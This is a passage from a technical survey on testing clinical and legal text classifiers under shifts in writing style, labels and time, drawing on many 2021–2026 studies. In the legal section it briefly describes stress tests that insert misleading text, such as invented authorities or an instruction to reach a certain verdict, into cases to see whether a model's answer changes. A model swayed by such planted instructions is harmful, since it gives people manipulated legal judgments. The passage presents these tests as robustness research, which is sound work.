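| Deletion | Denies alcohol. | The buyer paid in full on 3 May. |
| New style | He told me that he had taken cocaine on two occasions in the past week. He does not drink. | The purchaser having remitted the entire price on 3 May, the vendor at no time effected delivery. |
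| New fact | Patient last used cocaine two years ago. Denies alcohol. | The buyer paid in full on 3 May, and the seller delivered the goods a week later. |

A short program with a word list can produce the typos, abbreviations and synonyms, and none of them changes the right label here. Deletion is riskier. Without its first sentence, the note doesn't mention drugs, so the right label depends on whether labels describe the note or the patient. Deleting the sentence about alcohol would have been harmless. A change of style usually requires a language model, and the clinical version contains a typical fault, the word "he", which gives the patient a sex that the original did not mention. The new facts in the last row deliberately change the labels to past drug use and a dismissed claim.

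Even small edits can change the meaning by accident. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 edits in 11 families and uses a language model to judge whether the edited text still means the same. The judge found the same meaning after all the formatting edits, such as extra spaces, but after only 74% of word-level edits, such as typos, synonyms and dropped function words, and 15% of a control group of edits that change the content. The texts were mostly short and general. Small edits are riskier in clinical notes, where losing the word "denies" reverses a finding. Tran also reports that swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each tested model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged, because the errors cancelled out.

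Whether an edit keeps the label depends on the task. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier that sorts medical articles by study design. In a sentence about case-control studies of colorectal cancer, the researchers first replaced the disease with "large intestine cancer", then with a bladder cancer, and finally also deleted a few words at random. The label stays correct because the article still describes case-control studies, but the swap to bladder cancer would make the label wrong for a classifier that assigns diagnoses. The researchers swapped only kinds of term that seldom affect study design, such as drugs, diseases and places, and a different task would need a different list.

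A prompt for changing a document's style should specify what may change and what must stay. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) prompts a model to match one clinician's headings, abbreviations, sentence fragments and order of problems without changing the clinical content. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) adds a list of terms that the model must copy exactly, then checks that the terms that define the label are still present. Models tend to correct mistakes, so the prompts in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which rewrites medical answers in four styles, include an example of a wrong answer that stays wrong. Clinical notes need the same precaution because a doctor's mistaken diagnosis is part of the record.

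### The same note by another caregiver

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, tried to stop classifiers from treating one doctor's style as a sign of a patient's condition. They estimated how each patient's note would have read if another caregiver had written it. If all caregivers wrote about all patients, style would carry no information about the condition. With $N$ patients and $K$ caregivers, the classifier $h$ is therefore trained to minimise its average loss $\ell$ over all the versions:

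$$\hat R_{aug}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat x_i(c)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat x_i(c)$ is the estimated version of patient $i$'s note by caregiver $c$. The label $y_i$ is the same in every version.

Feder and colleagues estimate these versions in two ways. One is to give a language model the original note and real notes that caregiver $c$ wrote about similar patients, and ask it to rewrite the original in the style of those examples. Patients are similar if their other records match, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. Suppose a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. Without matching, the model might treat the high reading as part of the caregiver's style and add one to the note of a patient whose blood pressure is normal.

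The other way uses difference-in-differences, a method common in economics, and works on embeddings instead of text. Each patient has a progress note from earlier in the stay and a discharge summary from the end. To estimate the summary that caregiver $c$ would have written for patient $i$, the researchers find a similar patient $j$ whose summary $c$ did write, and whose earlier note came from the same caregiver as patient $i$'s. They then add the change in $j$'s embeddings to $i$'s earlier note:

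$$\hat x_i(c) = x_{i,pre} + \rho(c, m_i), \qquad \rho(c, m_i) = x_j - x_{j,pre}$$

The symbol $m_i$ stands for the matching records. For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers and patient $j$'s notes went from (3, 1) to (4, 5), a change of (1, 4). If patient $i$'s earlier note was at (2, 1), adding this change puts the estimated summary at (3, 5).

Both methods assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same matching records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what the notes would have contained. This fails if one doctor gets the patients who look frail and frailty doesn't show in the laboratory results. Each caregiver must also have written notes about each kind of patient. The embedding method also assumes a constant effect, so that caregiver $c$ would have changed the embeddings of similar patients by the same amount. A doctor who writes at length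 about complicated stays and briefly about simple ones would violate this assumption, unless the matching records capture how complicated the stay was.

Feder and colleagues trained their models on MIMIC-III, which has over 2 million notes on 38,597 adults by about 3,500 healthcare professionals. One task was to find mentions of clinical conditions in notes from i2b2-2010, a public collection that served as the unseen hospital. Adding the embedding-based versions to the training data raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, compared with the same encoder trained on the original notes. Reweighting (a relative of balanced sampling), IRM and a penalty based on MMD helped less. The ranking was the same on a second task, recognising the sections of a note without their headings, where the unseen notes came from a private collection. The embedding-based versions brought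 no gain on other MIMIC notes, as expected, because the link between style and condition still held there.

The researchers also tested the prompting method on restaurant reviews. They selected reviews so that mentioning food was strongly correlated with the rating (0.72), and tested on reviews without that correlation. The method raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75. When they asked the language model for more reviews without matching, accuracy fell to 0.62.

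### When the rewrites become the test

These studies all used the rewrites as training data and tested the classifiers on real text, so a bad rewrite could lower the score but couldn't make the method look better than it was. In a shift test, the rewrites are the test data, so their faults directly affect the result.

Flawed rewrites do more harm in a test set than in a training set. In a simulation by Feder and colleagues that used numbers in place of text, training on altered versions beat standard training and reweighting even when those versions covered only about a fifth of the distance to the new style. But a test set built that way would simulate only about a fifth of the expected shift, and a fragile classifier would look robust. Rewriting can also change a document's correct label. A model can average out a few wrong labels in its training set, but if 5% of the rewrites in a test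 set have the wrong label, a perfect classifier scores 95%.

The embedding method is a poor choice for testing because it produces no text, so nobody can read the result to check that the diagnosis is unchanged. It also tests only the part of the classifier that comes after the encoder. The prompting method is better for testing, with some changes. Feder and colleagues matched examples on the label as well as on other records, which could add phrases typical of that label to the rewrite and make it easier to classify. A tester can instead choose style examples with a mix of labels. These examples don't need labels for the classifier's task, so a few dozen notes from the new hospital may be enough. If the classifier's training set also contains rewrites, they should come from a different language model than the test's rewrites, or the classifier will already have been trained on the test's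 artificial style.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model rewrite the patient cases from 1,000 medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who describes symptoms through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models then chose from the original answer options. Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the financial one and 53.1% with the cultural one. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose the right disease when given the clinical version, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, when given the patient's.

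The voices differed in more than style. The clinical retellings averaged 117 words, and the two sets of patient retellings averaged 261 and 301. Almost all the clinical retellings gave the age as a number, but only about half of the patient retellings did, and most of the patient retellings added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences. On the 344 questions where neither patient retelling added more than one relevant detail, the models lost 9.4 points, close to the 9.6 points they lost overall. They lost 6.5 points on the 106 of those questions where both patient retellings also gave the age as a number. By accident, 84 of the financial retellings ended with the whole original case verbatim, and the models still lost 6.8 points on them.

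The one remaining difference is that the researchers generated the patients' voices at a much higher temperature, a setting that makes a language model's output more random. They therefore describe their result as sensitivity to these particular retellings rather than to voice alone. Using one temperature for all three voices would have avoided this problem.

### Edits that should and should not change a judgment

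In law, a model that ignores the facts of a case would get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether its answers stay the same after the text is edited. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides edits to criminal cases by whether they should change the outcome.

| What the edit alters | Examples | Should the judgment change? |
|---|---|---|
| Background of people or procedure | Defendant's sex or wealth, publicity of the trial | No |
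| Wording | Paraphrase, synonyms, new order, irrelevant narration | No |
| References to the law | A similar but inapplicable statute, an invented authority | No |
| Immaterial facts | Extra details that decide nothing | No |
| Pressure on the conclusion | Emotional framing, an instruction to reach a certain verdict | No |
| Elements of the offence | Conduct, amount, severity of harm, causation | Yes |
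| State of mind | Negligence in place of intent | Yes |
| Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, surrender to the police, repeat offending | Yes |
| Boundary between similar offences | Theft or fraud, robbery or extortion | Yes |

Deciding where an edit belongs in this table can require legal knowledge. For example, a defendant's unrelated past behaviour should make no difference, but a previous conviction may count as repeat offending. The edits don't change the law, so these tests simulate new cases but not new statutes.

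Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases under Chinese law. Each pair contains a case and an edited version of it, along with the articles that apply to each. In one pair, the edited version has the suspect surrender to the police, so the article on surrender also applies. They ran the edit tests on GPT-5.2 in four set-ups: a plain prompt, a prompt that sets out the steps of legal reasoning, a prompt with worked examples, and their own system, LexGuard. In LexGuard, one agent looks for facts that support the prosecution, another looks for facts that support the defence, and a logic solver checks which articles' conditions are met. They compared other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, only on unedited cases.

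| System | Score when the articles should change | Exact set of articles right | Correct answers lost after misleading text | Answers unchanged after misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning steps | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2, worked examples | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| LexGuard | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The first two columns of scores are good evidence that the solver helps a model respond to material changes. They are weaker evidence about particular kinds of edit, because one pair can combine several kinds. For example, the surrender example also adds an intermediary and a benefit to a bribery case. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown by kind of edit, the correct articles changed in 42% of the pairs with altered wording, which shouldn't happen if only the wording had changed.

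The last two columns have little to do with writing style. Chen and colleagues obtained them by adding misleading text to the case, such as an invented authority or an order to reach a certain verdict. This tests resistance to manipulation, whereas a new judge's way of writing would be a much milder change. The losses also rest on very few cases. In one of the two datasets, LexGuard was right on only 3 or 4 of about 36 cases per type of attack before the text was added, so its 100% loss under one attack means that it got three more cases wrong. Its overall loss of 0.499 is slightly lower than all eight figures in the breakdown, so the average must have come from a different set of cases. An answer also counted as "unchanged" only if it contained exactly the same articles, and a model can list different articles when it reads the same text twice. Running each unaltered case twice would show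 how much of the instability is due to the added text.

*PROSE* (2026), a study of bias towards guilty verdicts, has useful rules for writing edits that should change the outcome. It prompts a model to turn a guilty case into an innocent one by changing one element of the offence and keeping every other material fact where possible. The model must replace any sentence that conflicts with the new fact, so that the edited case doesn't say a defendant both knew a bicycle belonged to someone else and believed it was her own. The edit must also cover every act that would be enough to convict. If the defendant took three bicycles and the edit explains away only one theft, the right verdict is still guilty.

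### What a paraphrase loses

A rewriting model may leave out facts that the label depends on. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, measured this by having three small language models paraphrase 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC databases. For each of four tasks, they trained one classifier on the original notes and others on the paraphrases, then tested each on the same kind of note.

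Paraphrasing the notes had little effect on broad predictions. For death in hospital, ROC-AUC was between 0.86 and 0.88 on both original and paraphrased notes, and readmission within 30 days was also about as predictable as before. The accuracy of assigning patients to one of 369 billing groups stayed about the same for two of the paraphrasing models and fell by about two points for Qwen 2.5. But assigning detailed diagnosis codes, with 7,942 to choose from, became clearly less accurate. The micro-F1 (an F1 score over all code assignments together) was 0.564 on the original notes, and the table gives the scores for the paraphrases.

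| Paraphrased | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a whole note | 0.458 | 0.522 | 0.452 |
| In chunks of about 150 words | 0.539 | 0.549 | 0.519 |

Paraphrasing whole notes therefore lowered scores by 4 to 11 points, and paraphrasing in chunks lowered them by 2 to 5. A check of individual facts in a small sample of notes suggests that the main cause was omission. In five notes of more than 2,000 words, Llama preserved only 31% of the facts when it paraphrased the whole note and 79% when it worked in chunks. However, chunking reduced the share of statements that the original supported from 90% to 87%, probably because the model filled in context that was in another chunk.

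Some of the errors would change the correct answer in a test with labels like those in SHAC. One paraphrase called a patient a non-smoker although the note mentioned tobacco use, and another turned a current smoker into a former one. The three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a current large model would probably lose less information. But a tester who works with private notes may have to run a small model on the hospital's own computers.

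These results also show why a tester should calculate the target drop. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on paraphrases, so unfamiliar style can't explain the lower scores on diagnosis codes. The loss corresponds to $SS - TT$. If a tester trained on real notes and tested on whole-note paraphrases by Llama, about 11 points of the source drop would come from this loss, and the target drop would be closer to the effect of style.

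The same paraphrases were still useful for training. When Liu and colleagues added Mistral's chunked paraphrases to the original training notes and tested on real notes, micro-F1 rose from 0.564 to 0.570 overall and from 0.04 to 0.10 on rare codes.

### Checking the rewrites

The most direct check is to have experts label a random sample of the rewrites without seeing the original documents or their labels. The sample should include some unedited documents, because experts don't always reproduce the original labels even when the text hasn't changed. Suppose their labels differ from the originals for 6 of 200 rewrites and for none of the unedited documents. The estimated rate of changed labels is then 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1% to 6%. If the classifier's accuracy fell by 5 points, changed labels alone might explain the drop. The tester can then correct the labels in the sample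 and recompute the drop on it.

Experts who check the rewritten documents should also be told to look for added details. Three physicians rated 300 of Singh and colleagues' retellings and reported no omitted or altered facts. But when language models listed what the retellings had added, they found at least one relevant detail in about 80% to 90% of the patients' versions. Physicians who check only for missing facts can overlook an invented symptom that points to another disease.

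Experts are less suited to judging whether a rewrite resembles the new author's real notes. Feder and colleagues suggest checking this with two-sample tests, which assess whether two sets of documents could have come from the same distribution. A simple version trains a classifier to distinguish rewrites from real notes by that author about similar patients. If the classifier labels 124 of 200 unseen notes correctly, its accuracy is 62%. This is more than three standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so the rewrites are recognisably different. The words the classifier relies on may show the reason, such as a phrase the language model overuses.

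A set of rewritten notes can pass this test even if its labels are wrong. If the rewriting model moved diagnoses between patients' notes, for example, the set as a whole would still look realistic. The test also requires real notes in the new style, which don't exist if the hospital hasn't introduced its new template yet.

A tester can have the same language model, at the same temperature, rewrite each document twice, once in the new style and once in the original style as a control. The control separates the effect of the new style from the effect of the model's rewriting habits. Suppose a classifier gets 88% of the original notes right, 84% of the control rewrites and 78% of the new-style rewrites. Of the 10-point drop in accuracy, 4 points come from rewriting and 6 from the change of style. The control is weakest when the model copies most of the original, because the control then loses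 fewer facts than the new-style rewrite does. The tester can detect this by comparing how many words changed in each version.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, avoid the copying problem by rewriting twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score the answers of language models, but it can be adapted to classifiers. Let $f$ be the classifier's score and $Re(x,w)$ the document $x$ rewritten in style $w$, where 0 is the original style and 1 the new one. The effect of the new style on a document is then:

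$$\delta = f\big(Re(x,1)\big) - f\big(Re(Re(x,1),0)\big)$$

The tester rewrites the document in the new style, rewrites the result back into the old style, and compares the two rewrites. If the language model always corrects typos, it corrects them in both rewrites and the effect cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of $\delta$ is an unbiased estimate under two main conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the style.

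Clinical notes may well fail to meet the first condition. A model that turns full sentences into terse fragments can drop details that it can't restore when it turns the fragments back into sentences. The version rewritten twice may also have lost more facts. When Liu and colleagues had their models paraphrase the same notes five times over, performance on diagnosis codes kept falling, while readmission remained as predictable as before. With detailed labels, the second rewrite could therefore lower the control's score and make the effect of style look too small. A control made in one step avoids this problem, so running both is better when resources allow.

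Repeating the test with a second language model also helps. On whole notes, micro-F1 on the diagnosis codes differed by 6 points between Llama's and Mistral's paraphrases, although both models had the same instructions. If a classifier loses accuracy on only one model's rewrites, that model's omissions or habits are a more likely cause than the new style.

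## Simulating changes in the labels and in the labelling rules

A hospital can open a vascular surgery clinic, or a parliament can create a new offence, without changing how doctors or courts write. Testers simulate this by relabelling existing documents, which takes less work than rewriting them. But the results are easy to misread, because a classifier can score much lower without having learned anything wrong.

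### How much of the loss is arithmetic

A trained classifier can only choose among the labels in its training set. If 30% of later documents carry new labels, it gets all of them wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 70% until someone retrains it. A classifier that is right about 90% of the other documents would be right about 63% overall. Any classifier with 90% accuracy would lose the same 27 points, because the loss is determined by the tester's choice of 30%.

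Macro-F1 can fall further than accuracy. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 referrals belong to dermatology, 300 to cardiology and 300 to vascular surgery, a new specialty whose patients used to go to cardiology. A classifier that follows the old rules perfectly sends 600 referrals to cardiology, so its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 1 for dermatology, 0.67 for cardiology and 0 for vascular surgery, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.56. If only 10 of the referrals belonged to vascular surgery, accuracy would be 99% but macro-F1 would be only 0.66.

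Some changes to the labels need no retraining at all:

| Change | What the old classifier gets wrong | Repair without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels merge | Nothing, apart from the name | Convert both old labels to the new one |
| One label splits | Every part except, at best, one | Use the name of the largest part |
| A label appears for new matters | All documents with that label | None |
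| A label disappears | Documents it still gives that label | Take the next most probable label |
| A rule changes | Documents the change affects | Add a hand-written rule, if the text states the deciding fact |

The tester should make these repairs before scoring, since any competent hospital would make them. Otherwise, a merger of two clinics will look like a model failure.

When a yes-or-no rule changes, a better classifier can lose more. Let $r$ be the share of documents whose label flips and $a$ the classifier's accuracy under the old rule, and assume that it was equally accurate on the documents that flip. It is now right about those documents only where it used to be wrong:

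$$\text{new accuracy} = (1-r)\,a + r\,(1-a), \qquad \text{loss} = r\,(2a-1)$$

If 10% of labels flip, a classifier with 90% accuracy loses 8 points and one with 60% accuracy loses only 2. The tester should therefore report accuracy separately for documents with changed and unchanged labels. Scoring the same documents under both labelling rules also prevents a change in the patients from contributing to the loss.

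### Clinical-ShiftEval

*Clinical-ShiftEval* (Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan, 2026) presents a framework for such tests and applies it to the Chilean Waiting List Corpus. In Chile's public health system, a general practitioner who refers a patient to a specialist gives the reason in free text. One task is to predict the specialty from that text, and the other is to predict whether the patient has priority because the law guarantees treatment of the condition within a set time. Staff usually check priority by hand, and a mistake can leave a patient on the slower list.

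The framework has two parameters. The first, label-set incompatibility, changes the set of labels, and the researchers apply it to the specialties. The second, task definition evolution, changes what a label means or the rule for assigning it, and they apply it to priority. In both cases they make a controlled transition between two periods in real data, so that a model prepared for the first period is tested on the labels of the second.

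A tester can build a similar transition by dividing the referrals into two sets, keeping each patient's referrals together. To simulate a new specialty, the tester relabels its referrals in the first set with the specialty that used to handle them, and leaves the new label in the second. Deleting those referrals from the first set would also make the label appear only in the second, but it would change the training documents. To simulate a new priority rule, the tester labels the first set under the old list of guaranteed conditions and the second under the new one.

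| Approach | Loss of F1 when the label set changed | Loss of F1 when the rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional supervised models | up to 82% | up to 43% |
| Prompted language models | 35% | 10% |
| Hybrid method | about 8% | about 8% |

These losses are probably relative. *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings* (Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan, 2025) covers what appear to be the same two tasks, with 48 specialties and a yes-or-no priority label. Its best fine-tuned encoders reached a macro-F1 of about 0.54 on specialty and 0.89 on priority. A score of 0.54 can't fall by 82 points, but a relative loss of 82% would take it to about 0.10. An absolute loss would be possible only if the later study used fewer specialties or a more lenient average, such as one that gives common specialties more weight. On priority, a relative loss of 43% would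 take 0.89 to 0.51, roughly what guessing achieves when half the referrals have priority.

The prompted models' starting score matters too. In the 2025 study, the best result from prompting on priority was 0.57, from Llama 2 with five worked examples. A 10% loss would reduce that to 0.51, the same as the old classifier, so a hospital would gain nothing by switching to a prompt. But Villena and colleagues also found that retraining overtook the other approaches only when it included at least 30% of the second period's data. If the prompted models had only matched the old classifier, a little retraining should have been enough to overtake them. The researchers therefore probably used a better prompted model or measured every loss from the same baseline. As with source drop, the score after the change is more useful to a hospital than the percentage lost.

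The 30% threshold is also hard to transfer to another hospital, because it depends on how much data the second period contains. The 2025 specialty dataset had 3.4 million training referrals. If the second period held half of them, 30% would be about 510,000. Chilean clinics produce these labels in their ordinary work, so they could wait for enough to accumulate, but a hospital that pays doctors to label notes could not afford that many. The number needed probably also differs between tasks. In 2025, Villena and colleagues got close to the best priority score with very little training data, while the specialty score kept rising almost in line with the amount of data. A tester should therefore report the crossover as a number of labelled documents, separately for each new label if possible.

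### Why a prompt can carry a new definition

A fine-tuned classifier usually ends in a layer with one output for each training label, so it has no output for vascular surgery. On the priority task, the two outputs stay the same, but the weights that determine how they are assigned were fitted to past decisions. The developer can't change one condition of the labelling rule by editing those weights and has to train the model on new examples.

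A prompted model receives the labels and the labelling rule as text, along with each document. Chile's health guarantees changed on 1 December 2025, and *Problemas de salud garantizados según D.S. N°29, de 2025* (2025), a copy of the revised list from the health insurer Cruz Blanca, notes that the age limit for operable congenital heart disease was removed. A referral for an adult with this condition can therefore have a different label before and after that date. A developer using a prompted model can make the change by deleting the age limit from one line of the prompt. A classifier trained before the change may have learned from thousands of examples that adults with this condition have no priority, and it will continue to reject their referrals.

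This works only if someone has written the rule down and the model can apply it. Clerks often follow habits that appear in no guideline. A classifier can learn these habits from past labels, but not from a prompt. A general model may also be unfamiliar with specialist protocols. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* found that language models performed poorly at emergency triage, and suggests that this may be because their training text contained little about triage protocols.

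To check whether the model follows the written definition, the tester can run it on the same documents with the old definition and then with the new one. If the answers change mostly on the documents that the revision affects, the model is applying the definition it was given. If they barely change, it may be relying on the old definition from its training data, or on a general idea of which illnesses are urgent.

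Prompting can also use new labels that nobody counts. A developer who rewrites the instructions after seeing errors on second-period documents has used those documents' labels, even if the model's weights never change. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* recommends testing revisions on a separate development set and never on the final evaluation set. For a fair comparison with retraining, the labels on any second-period documents in that development set should count as new labels too.

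### Invented and real rule changes

Villena and colleagues say that they validated the framework and that it "reliably simulates realistic levels of clinical change". Their abstract supports this with controlled, interpretable drops in performance, but mentions no comparison with an actual revision of Chile's specialties or guarantees. The drops show that raising the parameter makes the task harder, but not which value would match a real revision.

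Losses this large suggest very large changes. By the formula above, a fall from 0.89 to 0.51 means that about half of the labels flipped, if the two classes are about equally common and F1 therefore behaves much like accuracy. For specialties, if the F1 is macro-averaged and the classifier keeps its usual score on the familiar ones, an 82% loss means that 82% of the labels are new. Fewer new labels would produce the same loss if their referrals also reduced the precision of the old ones, as in the cardiology example.

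The real revision of 2025 looks much smaller. Superintendencia de Salud's *Circular IF N° 517* (2025), a notice from Chile's health regulator, adds three health problems to the existing 87. The number of problems is only a rough guide to how many labels would change, because one common illness can account for more referrals than 20 rare ones. Experts could estimate $r$, the share of labels that change, by labelling a sample of referrals under both lists. If 6 of 300 labels changed, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1% to 4%, and a classifier with 89% accuracy would lose about 1.6 percentage points. Near-total replacement of the labels, such as American hospitals' move from the ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10 in 2015, is rare, and hospitals know about it years ahead.

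*Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling* (Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared an invented rule change with a real one, although neither was clinical or legal. In the real change, Amazon revised its guidelines for judging whether a product matches a customer's search. For example, clothes one size away from the request could now count as a substitute instead of irrelevant. Human judges labelled 62,500 pairs of searches and products in 12 languages under the new guidelines. For the invented change, the researchers took news articles on four topics and reversed whether a reader found each topic relevant, except for business.

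They then fine-tuned the old classifier on different numbers of new labels. In a second method, they attached to the text a description of each possible label change, such as "changed from irrelevant to substitute match", and trained the model to judge which description was right. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with the descriptions in English.

| New labels | Real change, fine-tuned | Real change, with descriptions | Invented change, fine-tuned | Invented change, with descriptions |
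|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old classifier) | 0.35 | – | 0.23 | – |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Training on 1,000 new labels restored almost all of the performance after the invented change, but barely improved on the old classifier after the real one, where fine-tuning on 10 or 100 labels made it worse. A labelling budget based on the news experiment would therefore have been far too small for the real change. The tasks also differ in language and number of labels, so the realism of the rule can't explain the whole difference in results. Still, Roychowdhury and colleagues also think the reversal is simpler to learn than Amazon's subtler revisions.

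The reversal is simple enough that some of the scores can be calculated in advance. If the four topics are equally common, a perfect classifier under the old rule would score 0.20 under the new one, close to the measured 0.23. The description method also received each article's true old label, which no deployed model would have. Reversing every old label without reading the article would score 0.73, the same score the method achieved with 10 new labels.

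The descriptions do seem to help because of what they mean. When the researchers replaced the label names with "cat", "lion", "zebra" and "dog", scores were much lower than with the original names if few examples had new labels, but the gap closed as that number grew. This fits the explanation for prompting, since a definition in words is most useful before there are enough examples to learn it from.

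Amazon's own classifier, a larger model, lost 8.09 points of macro-F1 after the guidelines changed. Judges relabelled a quarter of the old pairs, and fine-tuning the classifier afterwards recovered about half of the loss. The description method, with descriptions in each customer's language, ended 1.6 points above the original score. For a routine change of rules, a loss of 8 points is a more plausible starting assumption than a loss of 43%, although one company's revision can't set a standard for hospitals.

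### Revised topics and new offences

Legal publishers and archives face the same problem when they revise their subject headings. The drone legislation from the first section belongs under transport until the thesaurus has a heading for drones, when its correct label changes. A tester can simulate this by merging some of today's narrow headings into their parent headings for training and restoring them for the test.

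The closest evidence comes from medicine, where MeSH, a hierarchical thesaurus for indexing biomedical research, changes every year. *Beyond Annual Revisions* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2023) studies concept drift in MeSH. *Technical Report on Dealing with Concept Drift* (Tsoumakas, Karlos and colleagues, 2023), from a related project, tracks how well a model predicted each heading from 2013 to 2019 and how the heading's usage changed. Both measures can reveal drift in a heading whose name stayed the same. A test of legal classifiers that only adds and removes headings would miss this drift, so it should also track scores for the headings that stay. The MeSH studies don't show how large the loss in performance would be in law.

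Testers need to take more care with dates when they simulate a new offence. Ukraine, for instance, made collaboration an offence in 2022, but later judgments could still concern earlier conduct. Criminal law generally doesn't apply to acts committed before it came into force, although many countries make an exception for a later law that is milder. The right label therefore depends on when the defendant acted, and for some years courts apply the old and new rules side by side. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 later judgments describe conduct that a new offence covers, but in 60 of them the conduct came before the law, so only 40 should receive the new label. A tester who goes by the date of the judgment would relabel all 100, simulating a shift of 10% instead of 4%, and would mark a classifier wrong for labelling the other 60 correctly.

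## Testing legal classifiers on later periods and other courts

Courts and parliaments date what they publish, so a tester can often study a real change instead of inventing one. The tester picks a past date, trains a classifier only on earlier documents, and tests it on later ones. This shows how the classifier would have performed if a developer had built it on that date and left it in use. Clinical data don't always allow this. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, considered using MIMIC-III but could not split its discharge summaries by date, because anonymisation had replaced the real dates with false ones.

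The replay is not exact because, as *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* points out, most research on predicting judgments uses texts that courts published after they had decided. Even a section that only states the facts can hint at the outcome. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) reports that in Switzerland the court drafts the facts together with its reasoning and often words them to support it.

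### Four ways to split an archive

| Design | Training documents | Test documents | What the scores leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random share of all years | The rest, from the same years | Any effect of time |
| Single chronological split | Everything before one date | Everything after it | Whether the later period was unusual |
| Rolling split | Everything before each of several dates | The period just after each date | How a model ages if nobody retrains it |
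| Matrix of periods | Each period, or everything up to its end | Every period | Which change caused a loss |

The choice between a random and a chronological split can matter more than the choice of model. In *MultiEURLEX*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos (2021) split the same 65,000 EU laws both ways and fine-tuned BERT to assign subject headings from a thesaurus of 7,390. For a law with five correct headings, the score is the percentage of the model's top five that are correct. BERT scored 74.0 on the random split and 48.4 on the chronological one, where the test laws date from 2012 to 2016. New headings explain part of the gap, since 371 of the 4,591 in use never occur in the earlier training laws.

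Chalkidis and Søgaard made the same comparison with broader topics. The scores are macro-F1.

| Documents | Topics | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK legislation | 18 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 12.2 |
| UK legislation | 69 | 45.6 | 36.6 | 9.0 |
| EU legislation | 20 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 12.1 |
| EU legislation | 100 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 9.4 |
| Biomedical articles | 16 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 1.0 |
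| Biomedical articles | 112 | 48.2 | 47.1 | 1.1 |

The UK test laws run to 16 years after the last training law, so a large loss there is unsurprising. The EU test laws end only six years after the training set, close to the five years for the biomedical articles, but the EU losses are about ten times as large as the biomedical ones. Topics therefore seem to change faster in legislation than in biomedicine.

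The two splits have different test documents, so these losses don't measure the effect of time alone. If recent laws are harder to classify than old ones, the chronological score will be lower even if training on older laws does not hurt the model. A cleaner design sets aside half of the most recent laws as a shared test set. The tester then trains one model on older laws alone and another on the same number of documents, mixing older laws with the remaining recent ones.

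Santosh and colleagues warn that a single cut-off date can also mislead, because it may fall next to an event such as Brexit or the Covid-19 pandemic that affects only one side of the split. They use a rolling split, which moves the date forward in steps of two years for legislation and one year for human rights cases, each time training on all the earlier data and testing on the next period. Testing only on the next period suits a developer who retrains regularly, but it gives too optimistic a score for a classifier that will be built once and used for a decade.

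### The matrix of periods

*Drift Happens* defines a "temporal drift matrix" that covers both cases. Divide the archive into $K$ periods. Let $f_i$ be the model trained on everything up to the end of period $i$, and let $D_j$ be the test documents from period $j$. Each entry is then one score:

$$M_{ij} = \text{perf}(f_i, D_j)$$

Entries with $j = i$ are scores on the latest period in the training data, and entries with $j > i$ are scores on later periods. The researchers test each model on the held-out 30% of documents from periods it trained on, and on every document from later periods. They summarise the matrix by the average score on the diagonal, the average score over all entries with $j > i$, and the difference between the two, which they call decay.

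This average can show decay where there is none. Suppose there are three periods and nothing changes over time, but the models improve with more data and score 70, 80 and 90 on documents from any period. The diagonal averages 80. Two of the three future entries come from the first model and one from the second, so the future average is 73.3 and the measured decay is 6.7 points. Comparing entries within a row avoids this problem, and the researchers also report decay for individual training cut-offs.

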